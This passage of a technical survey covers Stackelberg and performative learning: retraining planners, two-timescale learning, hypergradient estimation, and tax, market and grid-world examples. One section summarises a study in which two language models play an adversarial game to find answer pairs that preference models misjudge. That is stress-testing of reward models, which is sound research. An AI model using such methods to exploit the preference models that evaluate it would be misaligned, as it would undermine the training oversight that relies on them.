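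Farina and Perdomo's paper on online algorithms gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about how followers respond. The planner runs any learning method whose average regret shrinks to zero, such as retraining on all past data when its reward is curved, and picks at random among the policies it used. No single policy would have done noticeably better on the behaviour this mixture produces. For a curved reward, the possible improvement after *T* rounds is roughly 1/*T*, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

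In the all-or-nothing worker example with *c* = 1.5, retraining on all past data makes the rate hover around one half, and the worker works about three quarters of the time. The planner averages about 0.19, compared with −0.17 in the original cycle, but it would earn 0.31 if it kept the rate just below one half. The guarantee also assumes that followers respond to the policy drawn, so a tax office would have to announce each rate before people decided how much to work.

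Every round requires putting a new policy into force, which may be much harder than collecting data. In their paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture in about *d* × log(1/error) deployments, where *d* is the number of settings the planner can adjust. Halving the error therefore adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas with the earlier method it at least roughly doubles the number needed. They also show that if ρ is at most 1, the planner can average the policies in such a mixture and use the result as a single stable policy.

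When ρ is above 1, a single stable policy may be very hard to find even if one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the general problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which no efficient method is known or expected. This holds even when rewards are quadratic and followers respond linearly. A planner with one tax rate can still solve *t* = (1 − *t*)/*c* by hand, but the difficulty could affect a planner with hundreds of interacting settings.

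### Retraining in reinforcement learning

When a planner acts over many steps, its policy changes what followers do, which can change where an action leads as well as its reward. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to this case. In each round, the planner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, treating the current rewards and transitions as fixed, and then the environment responds to the new policy.

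They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. They then subtract λ/2 times the sum of the squares of these frequencies from the planner's reward. This penalty provides the curvature, much as the administrative cost does for the tax. They prove that retraining converges if

λ > 12*S*√*S* (2*a* + 5*Sb*)/(1 − δ)⁴.

Here *S* is the number of states, *a* and *b* are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions, and δ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. Even a small problem requires a very large λ. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and fixed transitions, λ must exceed about 76,000. If no step earns more than 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the planner's choices.

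In the experiment, much smaller penalties were enough. A principal and several followers steered one character across a grid to a goal. The principal chose a direction, and a majority of followers could override it, though doing so reduced their own reward. Each follower had a slightly different map, so they sometimes disagreed with the principal. With λ = 1, retraining settled when followers shifted gradually toward better actions, but not when they switched sharply to whatever looked best. When they responded moderately, it settled only if λ was large enough. A principal that took gradient steps also needed to keep them small.

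The principal in these runs knew exactly how the followers had responded. When it had to learn their responses from samples instead, it ended up near the stable policy, and more samples brought it closer. A planner learning from samples sees only the states its current policy reaches, so the theory for this case also assumes that the samples cover the states the next policy will need.

Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the guarantee to a standard model of problems with very many states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) allows for followers who adapt only partly between rounds.

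Mixing policies helps less here than it does in prediction. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) proves that, however the environment responds, a mixture can always reach a point where no small change to the policy would help. A large change might still help a great deal. A version of Mandal's example has five stages with two actions at each. The same action is safe at every stage and the other ends the run, and the environment makes safe whichever action is worse for the current policy. A planner that chooses almost at random survives about 3 per cent of the time, and changing its choice at any one stage makes no difference, but always choosing the first action would survive half the time on the same mix of environments. Mandal shows that this gap can be kept small if the policy has only a limited effect on the transitions. The result is theoretical,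 with no experiments, but it applies directly to planners because followers who best-respond can easily break this condition.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their planner tries small variations on its policy, measures the reward of each after the environment has responded, and uses the differences to estimate the full slope. They prove that this method reaches the optimum in reasonable time, and it was more effective than retraining in their experiments. The proof requires smooth responses and a strong enough penalty, and the optimum is for the reward with that penalty included.

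### When retraining is good enough, and what the logs show

Retraining is reasonable when followers respond weakly and smoothly compared with the curvature of the planner's reward. It also works well when the planner and followers have the same objective, because the response term it leaves out is then close to zero. It needs no model of the followers, and each round is an ordinary learning problem.

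The planner can estimate ρ from its own record by dividing the size of each policy change by the size of the one before. With *c* = 2, the changes are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, a ratio of one half. With *c* = 0.5 and a start at 0.66, they double from 0.02 to 0.04 to 0.08, so the planner can detect the problem several rounds before the rate hits its limits. A small change doesn't prove that the policy has nearly settled. If ρ is 0.99 and the policy keeps moving in one direction, a step of 0.001 can mean that it still has 0.1 left to move.

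The log should also record the reward the planner expected from each new policy next to the reward it got after followers adapted. In the cycle with *c* = 0.5, the planner expects 0.75 each time it sets the rate to 1, but gets −0.25.

At a stable policy the two figures agree, so comparing them can't show that a better policy exists. To find one, the planner has to move away from the stable policy and wait for the worker to adapt. With *c* = 2 and the rate at 1/3, retraining predicts that a cut to 0.30 would lower the reward from 0.111 to 0.110, but once the worker has adapted, the reward is 0.120.

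Even that test can miss a failure if followers' behaviour depends on the past. Suppose *c* = 0.5 and the worker leaves the trade for good once the tax passes 0.6. Retraining sets the rate at 1 in the first round, the worker leaves, and the planner cuts the rate to 0. After that the policy stays fixed, every forecast is correct, and small changes to the rate bring in nothing. A planner that had started at 0.4 and stayed there would be earning 0.2.

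## Choose how fast each level learns

Most machine learning moves in small steps rather than the large jumps of retraining. At each step, the planner and the follower both adjust their policies slightly to raise their own reward, without waiting for the other to finish learning. The designer has to choose how large those steps are, and the usual choice is to let followers learn much faster than the planner, so that they have nearly adapted before it changes. This is called *timescale separation*.

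### A slow planner can still go the wrong way

Under the original tax, with no administrative cost, the slope of the worker's reward in its hours is 1 − *t* − *h*. At each step the worker changes its hours by a tenth of this slope, which closes 10 per cent of the gap between its hours and its best response. The planner changes the tax rate by a thousandth of the frozen slope, *h*, so its learning rate is a hundredth of the worker's.

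When the rate starts at 0.2 and hours start at 0.8, the worker keeps up with the planner almost perfectly. By roughly step 470, the rate reaches 0.5 and revenue is close to its maximum of 0.25. But the frozen slope is still positive, so the planner keeps raising the rate. By roughly step 4,300, the rate reaches 0.99 and revenue has fallen to about 0.01. A planner that learned ten times more slowly would follow the same path but take ten times as long.

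With the full slope, *h* − *t*, the tax rate and the hours both settle at 0.5, and the planner's speed affects only how they get there. Let *s* be the planner's speed divided by the worker's, and let *x* and *y* be the tax rate and the hours, each minus 0.5. For very small steps, *dx/dt* = *s*(*y* − *x*) and *dy/dt* = −*x* − *y*, where *t* in the derivatives is time. Both *x* and *y* shrink to zero for every positive *s*. They spiral in if *s*² − 6*s* + 1 is negative, which happens when *s* is between about 0.17 and 5.8. At equal speeds the spiral is mild, and a tax rate that starts at 0.2 overshoots to about 0.56 before returning to 0.5.

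Timescale separation doesn't help in this example. A planner learning at a twentieth of the worker's speed reduces its distance from 0.5 by about 1 per cent a step, compared with about 9 per cent at equal speeds. But the example is unusually easy because hours fall by one unit per unit of tax, whatever the worker's current hours. In most problems, the planner's estimate of the follower's response is accurate only when the follower is close to its best response, and a follower that learns quickly stays close.

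### What the two-timescale theorem guarantees

Fiez and colleagues analyse this kind of learning for a general planner and follower. At step *n* the two update their policies by

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + *a*ₙ × (full slope of *J* + noise)

*g*ₙ₊₁ = *g*ₙ + *b*ₙ × (slope of *F* in *g* + noise).

The planner computes its full slope at the follower's current behaviour, as if the follower had already settled. The noise represents the errors from estimating slopes from samples, which must average out to zero.

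The step sizes *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ must shrink slowly enough that each adds up to infinity, so that the learners can travel any distance, but fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out. The ratio *a*ₙ/*b*ₙ must also go to zero. The planner then changes so slowly that the follower has almost finished adapting to it at each step. One choice that works is *a*ₙ = 1/*n* and *b*ₙ = 1/*n*^(2/3), which makes the follower's step size 10 times the planner's at step 1,000 and 100 times at step 1,000,000.

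The theorem also requires smooth rewards and two convergence conditions. Under any fixed planner policy, the follower's learning must converge to the same response from every starting point. The planner's learning must also converge to the same policy from every starting point, assuming the follower always gives that response. If the policies also stay bounded, the pair converges with probability one.

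Fiez and colleagues tried those step sizes on two competing firms with unit costs of 5 and 2 and a price of 100 minus total output. When each firm treated the other's output as fixed, they converged to the Nash outputs of 30.67 and 33.67. When the first firm used the full slope and learned more slowly, they converged to the Stackelberg outputs of 46 and 26. At those outputs the first firm earns 1,058 instead of 940, and the second earns 676 instead of 1,133. In another test, with players choosing positions on a circle, the learners converged even though the follower's steps shrank as 1/√*n*, which is more slowly than the theorem allows.

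The theorem doesn't give a convergence time from an arbitrary start. A separate bound applies only once the pair has come close to a stable equilibrium, and shows that the pair is then likely to stay near it.

### Why zero-sum games are easier

Fiez and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, where the follower loses whatever the planner gains, every stable resting point of their learning rule is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. This means that the planner's policy is the best among nearby ones. They warn that in other games the learners may circle forever or settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

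A small made-up game shows how that can happen. The follower earns *h*²/2 + *th* and the planner earns 3*h*²/2 − *t*². When *t* is 0, the follower's worst choice is *h* = 0, since any other *h* earns it more. But the slope of its reward is zero there, so a planner that looks only at slopes mistakes this for a best response. The planner calculates that *h* falls by one for each unit of *t*, so the slope of its own reward, including the follower's response, is −2*t* − 3*h*. If both learn at the same speed, they spiral into *t* = *h* = 0, where the follower makes its worst choice. If the planner learns at less than half the follower's speed, they move away from that point. The theorem excludes this game because the follower never settles when *t* is fixed. With neural networks, a designer can rarely check whether the follower would settle.

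The learners cannot get stuck this way in a zero-sum game, because a small error by the follower barely changes the planner's full slope. The follower's mistakes therefore don't affect whether the planner's policy is stable.

The frozen slope also works in a zero-sum game once the follower has settled, because the response term is then close to zero, as it is when the planner and follower share the same reward. Timescale separation alone can then be enough. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a result of this kind for two learners that each follow their own frozen slope. They converge exponentially fast if they start close enough to a Stackelberg equilibrium and the follower learns fast enough. Convergence may not be guaranteed if they start further away.

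*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a game between two language models. Developers use preference models to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and the game is meant to find pairs that these models misjudge. The planner answers a prompt, and the follower reads the answer and writes an alternative. Five preference models then compare the two answers. The follower gets a higher reward when the five disagree, and the planner gets a higher reward when they agree. Both lose reward for drifting from their original behaviour.

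Their algorithm, Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent, multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on how well it scored. If *a* and *b* are the planner's and follower's step sizes and *p* and *f* are the weights on their penalties, the condition is

0 < *ap* < *bf* ≤ 1.

The policies then converge to the only equilibrium. Each step multiplies the bound on the planner's distance from it by 1 − *ap* and the bound on the follower's distance by 1 − *bf*. If *ap* is 0.1 and *bf* is 0.5, the planner's bound falls by 10 per cent a step and the follower's by 50 per cent.

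This game is easier than a tax in another way. The follower reads the planner's answer before replying, so it can learn a separate reply to every possible answer. Its learning problem therefore doesn't change when the planner's policy does, and only the planner has to adjust to the other's changing policy.

The proof covers policies stored as tables of probabilities. With neural networks, Formenti and colleagues found that training was very sensitive to the learning rates and often became unstable. Starting with a low learning rate, the usual remedy, didn't fix this. Instead, they had both models learn at the same speed at first, then gradually increased the follower's speed relative to the planner's.

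After training, 33.7 per cent of answer pairs caused as much disagreement as the top 10 per cent from the untrained models. The share of pairs that both caused this much disagreement and were judged wrongly by the preference models rose from 4.4 to 9.6 per cent. However, the total share judged wrongly fell from 34.3 to 19.4 per cent, so training made errors easier to spot without making them more common. A language model, not people, decided which answer was better.

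### Learning that goes round in circles

When a planner and follower act over many steps, each can keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the total future reward from each pair of actions in each state. Q-value iteration updates both tables repeatedly. The follower picks its best reply to each planner action according to its own table, the planner picks the action that does best given those replies, and both recalculate their tables from these choices. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) points out that without further conditions, this process may never settle, and the policies can instead repeat in a cycle, or *periodic orbit*.

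Two states are enough for a cycle. The planner acts in state 1 and the follower in state 2, and each chooses whether to keep play in its own state or move it to the other. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8.

| Action | Planner earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| Planner keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Planner passes | 0 | 3 |
| Follower keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Follower passes | 0 | 0 |

If the follower keeps, the planner can get 5 in total by keeping or 12 by passing, so it passes. The follower can then get 5 by keeping or 6.67 by passing play back and forth, so it passes too. The planner now earns nothing by passing, so it switches to keeping. The follower then earns nothing by passing, so it also switches to keeping, and the cycle starts again.

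A planner that could commit would always choose to keep. The follower's best response would be to keep as well, and the planner would get 5 from state 1 and 15 from state 2. Q-value iteration moves away from this policy because the planner treats the follower's behaviour in the other state as fixed, which is the same mistake a planner makes when it follows the frozen slope.

Jeong and Lee prove that after *n* updates the planner's Q-values are within

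6δⁿ/(1 − δ) + 3ε/(1 − δ)

of their Stackelberg values. Here δ is the discount factor and ε limits how much each side's value may depend on the other's choice. The first term vanishes with time but the second doesn't. In their own example, δ is 0.8 and the rewards require ε to be at least 0.5, so the bound never falls below 7.5, even though the planner's true Q-values are all under 3. The measured errors did shrink steadily toward zero. But the example has a single state and could not have cycled, because after one update the rewards alone determine which actions look best.

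### Speed decides what the planner measures

Most planners have to measure the followers' response by trying slightly different policies, as Chen and Huang's planner does. Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2024), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, prove that a planner can reach a Stackelberg equilibrium this way without knowing the follower's payoff, under the same conditions as earlier methods that required this knowledge.

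Relative speed matters much more for such a planner, because it determines how much of the follower's response the planner measures. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ratto, Williams and colleagues, 2026) shows this by running one algorithm at different speeds. The planner and follower each vary their own setting slightly, observe how their own cost changes, and move toward lower cost. If the planner varies its setting too fast for the follower to react, it measures the frozen slope and the pair approaches a Nash equilibrium. If the follower adapts between the planner's changes, the planner measures the full slope and the pair approaches a Stackelberg equilibrium.

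In the first example, the planner chooses *x*, the follower's best response is *y* = 2*x* − 1.5, and the planner's cost is *x*²/2 + 2*xy*. When the two learned at similar speeds, the planner ended up near the Nash choice of *x* = 0.6, where its cost is −0.18. When the follower learned about 2,500 times as fast as the planner, the planner ended up near *x* = 1/3, where its cost is −0.5. In the second example, two countries fish the same stock. The planner caught about 0.3 and the follower 0.9 when they learned at similar speeds, compared with 1.19 and 0.02 when the follower learned much faster.

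The planner must also change its policy slowly compared with its wiggles, and the follower's wiggles must be faster than everything else. In the proof, the required speeds grow extremely fast as the designer asks for more accuracy, but far smaller gaps between the speeds were enough in the simulations.

### How long to wait before judging a policy

The tax example shows what happens between these two extremes. Suppose the worker has settled at the current rate, and the planner tries a new one, waits *k* steps and then measures revenue. The worker closes 10 per cent of its remaining gap per step, so after *k* steps it has completed a share

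*q* = 1 − 0.9^*k*

of its adjustment. With a wait of one step, *q* is 0.1. At the optimal rate of 0.5, with 0.5 hours, raising the rate to 0.51 cuts hours only to 0.499 before the planner measures. Revenue appears to rise from 0.25 to 0.2545, so the planner keeps the higher rate. Once the worker has fully adapted, revenue is 0.2499.

In general, the slope the planner measures is *h* − *qt*. The planner stops changing the rate when this is zero and the worker has settled at *h* = 1 − *t*, which happens at

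*t* = 1/(1 + *q*).

| How the planner judges a rate | Share of response measured (*q*) | Final rate | Final revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.083 |
| After 8 steps | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| After 20 steps | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.249 |
| Average over 8 steps | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.194 |

A planner that doesn't wait ends up near the Nash rate of 1, and one that waits long enough ends up near the Stackelberg rate of 0.5. Averaging the reward over the whole wait, as reinforcement learning often does by adding up rewards, includes the early steps, when the worker has barely reacted. To get within 1 per cent of the best revenue, the planner must wait 50 steps if it uses the average and 17 if it uses only the last measurement. If the worker closed only 1 per cent of its gap per step, the wait using only the last measurement would be 170 steps.

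When a planner measures continually, its followers haven't settled at the start of each trial. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that a fixed wait is enough if followers carry on learning from where they were, because the planner's steps shrink and leave them less to catch up on. If followers started afresh in every round, the planner would lose some reward each time by using a fixed wait.

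The tax example meets their conditions but is still an exception. With a wait of one step, trying a tax rate of 0.51 appears to bring in 0.2545 and trying 0.49 appears to bring in 0.2455, so the planner moves away from the optimum. Smaller trials don't help, because the worker's lag shrinks only in proportion to them, and the planner still settles near 0.91. Their more cautious result, in which the wait grows without limit, holds here.

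### A test with language-model workers

*LLM Economist* measured the effect of the waiting time in a much more detailed simulated economy. It has 100 workers, each played by the language model Llama 3.1 8B with a short biography, such as a teacher who values public services or an entrepreneur who dislikes taxes. Their skills follow the distribution of US incomes in a 2023 census survey. At each step, every worker chooses how many hours to work a week, from 0 to 100, and the government divides the tax it collects equally among the workers.

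The planner is the same language model with a different prompt. It isn't trained further and learns only from the text it receives (*in-context* learning). Before each tax year, it receives the spread of incomes and workers' utility, a moving average of welfare, and the best tax schedules so far with the welfare they produced. It can raise or lower the rate in each of seven income brackets by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt includes instructions to try varied rates at first and settle on the best ones later.

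Welfare rose with the length of the tax year and then levelled off:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Tax years (approx.) | Welfare (% of optimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3 |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9 |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9 |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0 |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0 |

The levelling-off fits the roughly 120 steps that workers took to adapt to a new tax. It also resembles the waiting-time calculation. If the single worker needed 120 steps to close 99 per cent of its gap, a planner that averaged revenue over tax years of these lengths would end up with 47, 67, 95, 99 and 100 per cent of the maximum.

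But the total number of steps also rose, from 310 to 6,000, which gave the workers more steps in which to learn how to respond and might explain the result. The number of chances the planner had to change the tax can't explain it, because the run with the fewest tied for the best. A run of 6,000 steps with eight-step tax years would help to separate the effect of longer tax years from that of more total steps. The last two rows are easier to interpret because both used 6,000 steps. Doubling the wait from 128 to 256 made no difference there.

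How the planner searched mattered about as much as how long it waited. It reached 84.9 per cent of the optimum when its prompt told it both to try varied rates and to settle on the best ones. Removing the first instruction lowered this to 77.9 per cent, and removing the second lowered it to 63.0 per cent. Replacing Llama with the stronger models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o raised welfare from 90.0 per cent to 97.8 and 98.2 per cent respectively. Much of the shortfall that remained at long tax years therefore came from the language model rather than from too short a wait.

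*LLM Economist* also compares the planner's schedule with actual US federal tax rates and with a schedule in the tradition of Emmanuel Saez, an economist known for his formula for optimal tax rates. With seven brackets, the planner's schedule gave 93 per cent more welfare than the US rates, and the Saez schedule gave 114 per cent more. The Saez schedule also did better than the planner's in a simpler economy with three brackets and fully rational workers. Overall, the planner's schedule came within 10 to 35 per cent of the Saez schedule.

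The comparison is not fully independent, because the Saez schedules began as small variations on the planner's own solution. They show that there was room to improve that solution, but not how well the Saez method would do by itself. The US rates are a weak benchmark too, since Congress didn't design them to maximise this measure of welfare.

In another experiment, the workers elected a planner every tax year. With 100 workers, the winner changed almost every year, and each new planner reset the tax schedule. Welfare jumped under a good schedule and drifted under a poor one. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility than the other two.

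The workers' skills are fixed in all of these runs, so a wait of 128 steps is enough only for workers who change their hours. People who retrain or move house in response to a tax would take far longer to adjust.

### When the planner learns faster than its followers

Some planners react much faster than the people they deal with. A ride-hailing platform can change its prices within minutes of a drop in the number of drivers. Zrnic and colleagues describe drivers who exploited this by logging off together, waiting for the price to surge and then logging back on. In effect, the drivers moved first and the platform responded.

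Zrnic and colleagues prove that the side that learns more slowly can become the leader. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week. A spammer's results for the week depend on how the filter reacts to the new emails, and hardly at all on the filter that was running when the spammer wrote them. Spammers who learn from those results come to send whatever draws the most favourable reaction, so the pair approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the spammers lead.

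Letting people lead can be better for both sides. In one of the paper's models, a planner predicts an outcome from a score that people can inflate by up to 2 units, and people want a high prediction. If scores were honest, the planner would give the score a weight of 1. If the planner leads, people inflate their scores by the full 2 units whatever it does, so it gives the score a weight of only 0.2. People then gain 0.4, and the planner's loss is 0.4 higher than with honest scores. If people lead, they learn that the planner gives the score less weight when they inflate it more, and they stop at 1 unit. The weight is then 0.5, people gain 0.5, and the planner's extra loss is 0.25. In simulations with a related model, both sides also did better when people led, though the difference disappeared when people could alter their data only a little.

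The tax example shows the opposite. With an administrative cost of *c* = 2, a planner that reacts immediately sets the tax rate at half the worker's hours.

| Who leads | Tax rate | Hours | Planner's reward | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.281 |
| Neither (Nash) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Worker | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.250 |

When the worker leads, it works only 0.5 hours, because working more would raise the tax rate. The tax rate ends up the same as when the planner leads, but the worker works less and both earn less. If the planner commits to a rate of 0.25, the worker has no reason to hold back, because working more no longer raises the rate.

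With thousands of workers and a single tax rate, no worker could lower the rate much by working less, so each would treat it as fixed. A planner that learns fast would then end up at the Nash outcome unless the workers coordinated, as the drivers did.

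## Estimate how followers will respond to a policy change

A planner that waits for its followers to settle can measure their response by trying two nearby policies and comparing the rewards. This is slow when the planner has many settings, because each pair of trials measures the slope in only one direction. A tax schedule with seven brackets has seven slopes, and a neural-network planner may have millions.

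The *hypergradient* is the full list of these slopes, with the followers' response included. If *r* is the change in the follower's best response per unit of θ, then

hypergradient = ∂*J*/∂θ + *r* × ∂*J*/∂*g*.

The first part is the frozen slope and the second is the response term. A planner usually knows how its own reward depends on θ and *g*, so the hard part is finding *r*. The planner can calculate *r* from a model of the follower, estimate the response term from the follower's behaviour, or look for a good policy without doing either.

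### Calculating the response from the follower's reward

At the follower's best response, the slope of its reward, ∂*F*/∂*g*, is zero. If the policy changes slightly, the best response has to change by just enough to keep that slope at zero. Let *A* be the change in the slope per unit of θ and *B* the change per unit of *g*. Then *A* + *Br* = 0, so

*r* = −*A*/*B*.

This is *implicit differentiation*. For the original worker, the slope is 1 − *t* − *h*, so *A* and *B* are both −1 and *r* is −1, as before.

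The same formula works for several followers if *B* also includes their effects on each other. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives it for followers who each pay a charge on their own action. Suppose two factories share a power line, and each one's marginal cost is its own usage plus half the other's, plus its charge. Raising the first factory's charge by 0.03 cuts its usage by 0.04 and raises the other's by 0.02. A planner that ignored the second factory's response would expect a cut of 0.03.

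The formula gives the exact response if its inputs are exact. But the planner needs to know the curvature of the follower's reward, and *B* is very large when the follower has many parameters. For a network with 10,000 parameters, *B* has 100 million entries, and the planner has to invert it or do equivalent work. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, warn that this can require a lot of computation and be unstable.

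In reinforcement learning, the inverse may not exist. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, point out that the usual theory assumes the follower's objective is strongly curved, but a follower's total reward over many steps isn't. For example, many policies give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the reward is flat in that direction and *B* has no inverse.

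### Differentiating through the follower's learning

A *meta-gradient* method doesn't need the inverse. It follows the effect of a policy change through the follower's own learning steps. For the worker from the last section, who closes 10 per cent of its remaining gap per step, following *k* steps gives

*r* = −(1 − 0.9^*k*).

The planner multiplies this figure by the effect of hours on its reward and adds the frozen slope.

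If the planner follows too few of the follower's learning steps, it sets the tax too high, just like a planner that measures revenue too soon. Following more steps gives a more accurate slope but takes more computation, and the usual method of working backwards through the steps uses memory for each one. The planner also has to know how the follower learns, and the learning rule must be differentiable.

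Yang and colleagues applied meta-gradients to incentive design in 2022. Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, call this method a heuristic because it has no proof that the planner will converge.

### Reading the response from random choices

A follower that randomises reveals something about its response even while the policy stays the same. Suppose a worker either works one full unit of hours or stays at home. Working is worth 0.6 − *t* to the worker, who chooses it with probability

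*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.6 − *t*)/τ)).

The parameter τ, here 0.2, sets how random the worker's choices are. At a tax rate of 0.3, the worker works with probability *p* = 0.818, which falls by *p*(1 − *p*)/τ = 0.746 per unit increase in the tax rate. The response term is therefore −0.3 × 0.746 = −0.224, and the full slope of revenue is 0.818 − 0.224 = 0.594.

The planner can get the same figure from a covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together.

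| Worker's choice | Probability | Revenue | Change in worker's payoff per unit of tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.818 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Stays at home | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue times the payoff change averages −0.2453, and the product of their separate averages is −0.2006. The covariance is the difference, −0.0447, and dividing it by τ gives −0.224. The result is negative because a higher tax discourages the choice that earns the planner money.

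For this calculation, the planner needs to know only how often the worker works, how the tax changes the worker's pay and how random the worker's choices are (τ). It doesn't need the worker's effort cost. τ is the hardest of the three to find out. If the planner sees the worker working 81.8 per cent of the time but wrongly assumes that τ is 0.1, it doubles the response term and gets a slope of 0.370.

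### What happens as the randomness shrinks

The slope is useful only if the follower is random enough.

| Randomness τ | Slope at *t* = 0.3 | Slope at 0.6 | Slope at 0.7 | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.594 | −0.25 | −0.445 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.983 | −2.5 | −1.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | −14.5 | −0.003 | 0.56 |
| None | 1 | jump | 0 | just below 0.6 |

As τ shrinks, revenue falls over a narrower range of rates around 0.6. The worker goes from working 90 per cent of the time to 10 per cent over a range of about 4.4τ, which is 0.88 when τ is 0.2 and 0.044 when it is 0.01. With no randomness, revenue drops all at once at 0.6, and the slope at other rates does not reflect the drop. Even at τ = 0.01, if the planner starts at a rate of 0.7, the worker works only about one day in 22,000, so the planner has almost nothing to learn from.

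A designer can get a usable slope by modelling the worker as more random than it is, but the planner then sets its rate for the wrong worker. With τ = 0.2, it chooses a rate of 0.51. If the real worker always takes the better option, the planner collects 0.51 when it could have collected almost 0.6. Assuming too little randomness also reduces what the planner collects. If it assumes τ = 0.01 when the true value is 0.05, it sets the rate at 0.56 and collects 0.386 on average, when it could have collected 0.441.

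### Trajectories from longer problems

Over many steps, the follower's choice in one state also affects the rewards that come later. Let *Q*(*s*, *b*) be the planner's expected future reward after the follower takes action *b* in state *s*. Let *D*(*s*, *b*) be the change in the follower's own expected future reward per unit of θ, and let *D*(*s*) be the average of *D*(*s*, *b*) over the actions the follower might take in that state. The response term adds up

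*Q*(*s*, *b*) × (*D*(*s*, *b*) − *D*(*s*))/τ

along the follower's path, with later steps counting for less.

Thoma and colleagues' method, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent, estimates this sum from *trajectories*, records of the states a follower visits and the actions it takes. If θ affects only the follower's reward, the planner can find *D* by adding up how its own rules changed the rewards along each trajectory. If θ also affects which states the actions lead to, the planner needs the follower's values for the states it might reach, which depend on the follower's private reward.

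The follower can use any learning algorithm that gets close enough to its best response. Thoma and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the hypergradient falls in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* planner updates, provided the follower's error also shrinks. Halving this average takes about four times as many updates. The planner may still end up at a local optimum, where only a large change might help.

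Thoma and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four connected rooms. A follower walked to one of two goals, and the planner earned a reward if the follower passed through a particular cell on the way. The planner could redirect the follower by putting small penalties on cells, but doing so lowered its own reward. In two of nine settings, the method scored 0.91 and 0.73, while a method that computed the exact hypergradient scored 0.58 and 0.39. Thoma and colleagues suggest that noise in the estimates helped the planner escape a local optimum. But in the three settings where the follower acted most randomly, the exact method scored 0.10 to 0.12 higher.

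In a second test, the planner set an income tax and separate sales taxes on three goods for two groups of households. The method raised welfare by about 25 per cent. A planner that only compared the results of trial policies reached about the same welfare but took longer. It also set similar sales taxes on all three goods, even though the households had different preferences for them.

A planner that can control the follower's training can estimate the slope with far fewer training steps. Thoma and colleagues usually stop the training early and occasionally let it run longer, giving the longer runs more weight to correct the average. For an error of about 2^(−*K*/2) in the slope, this takes on the order of *K*² training steps on average instead of *K* × 2^*K*. When *K* is 10, that is 100 steps instead of about 10,000, leaving out constants, but the estimates become noisier as *K* grows.

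### The covariance method

Hyper Policy Gradient Descent needs to estimate *D*(*s*), the average over the follower's actions in a single state. This requires samples of different actions from that state, but in a large problem the follower may never return to it. Thoma and colleagues assume that the planner can restart the follower from any state and action, which is easy in a simulator but not with people.

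Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement by rearranging the covariance. A covariance stays the same whichever of the two quantities has its average subtracted. They subtract the average from the planner's future reward and use

(*Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*)) × *D*(*s*, *b*)/τ,

where *Q*(*s*) is the average of *Q*(*s*, *b*) over the follower's actions. *D*(*s*) has one entry for every setting the planner controls, while *Q*(*s*) is a single number that the planner can learn from all its past data. For a planner with 1,000 settings, the rearrangement replaces 1,000 averages in each state with one.

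Kudo and colleagues compared the methods in a 104-cell version of the four-room grid, using batches of 100 trajectories. The covariance method did better than the versions of Hyper Policy Gradient Descent that couldn't restart the follower. Those versions got worse as the follower became less random, because it then rarely took different actions from the same cell. At the lowest randomness, 0.001, they got stuck placing no penalties. However, the researchers had removed one of the grid's two goals partly to expose this weakness, since a follower with two goals varies its actions more.

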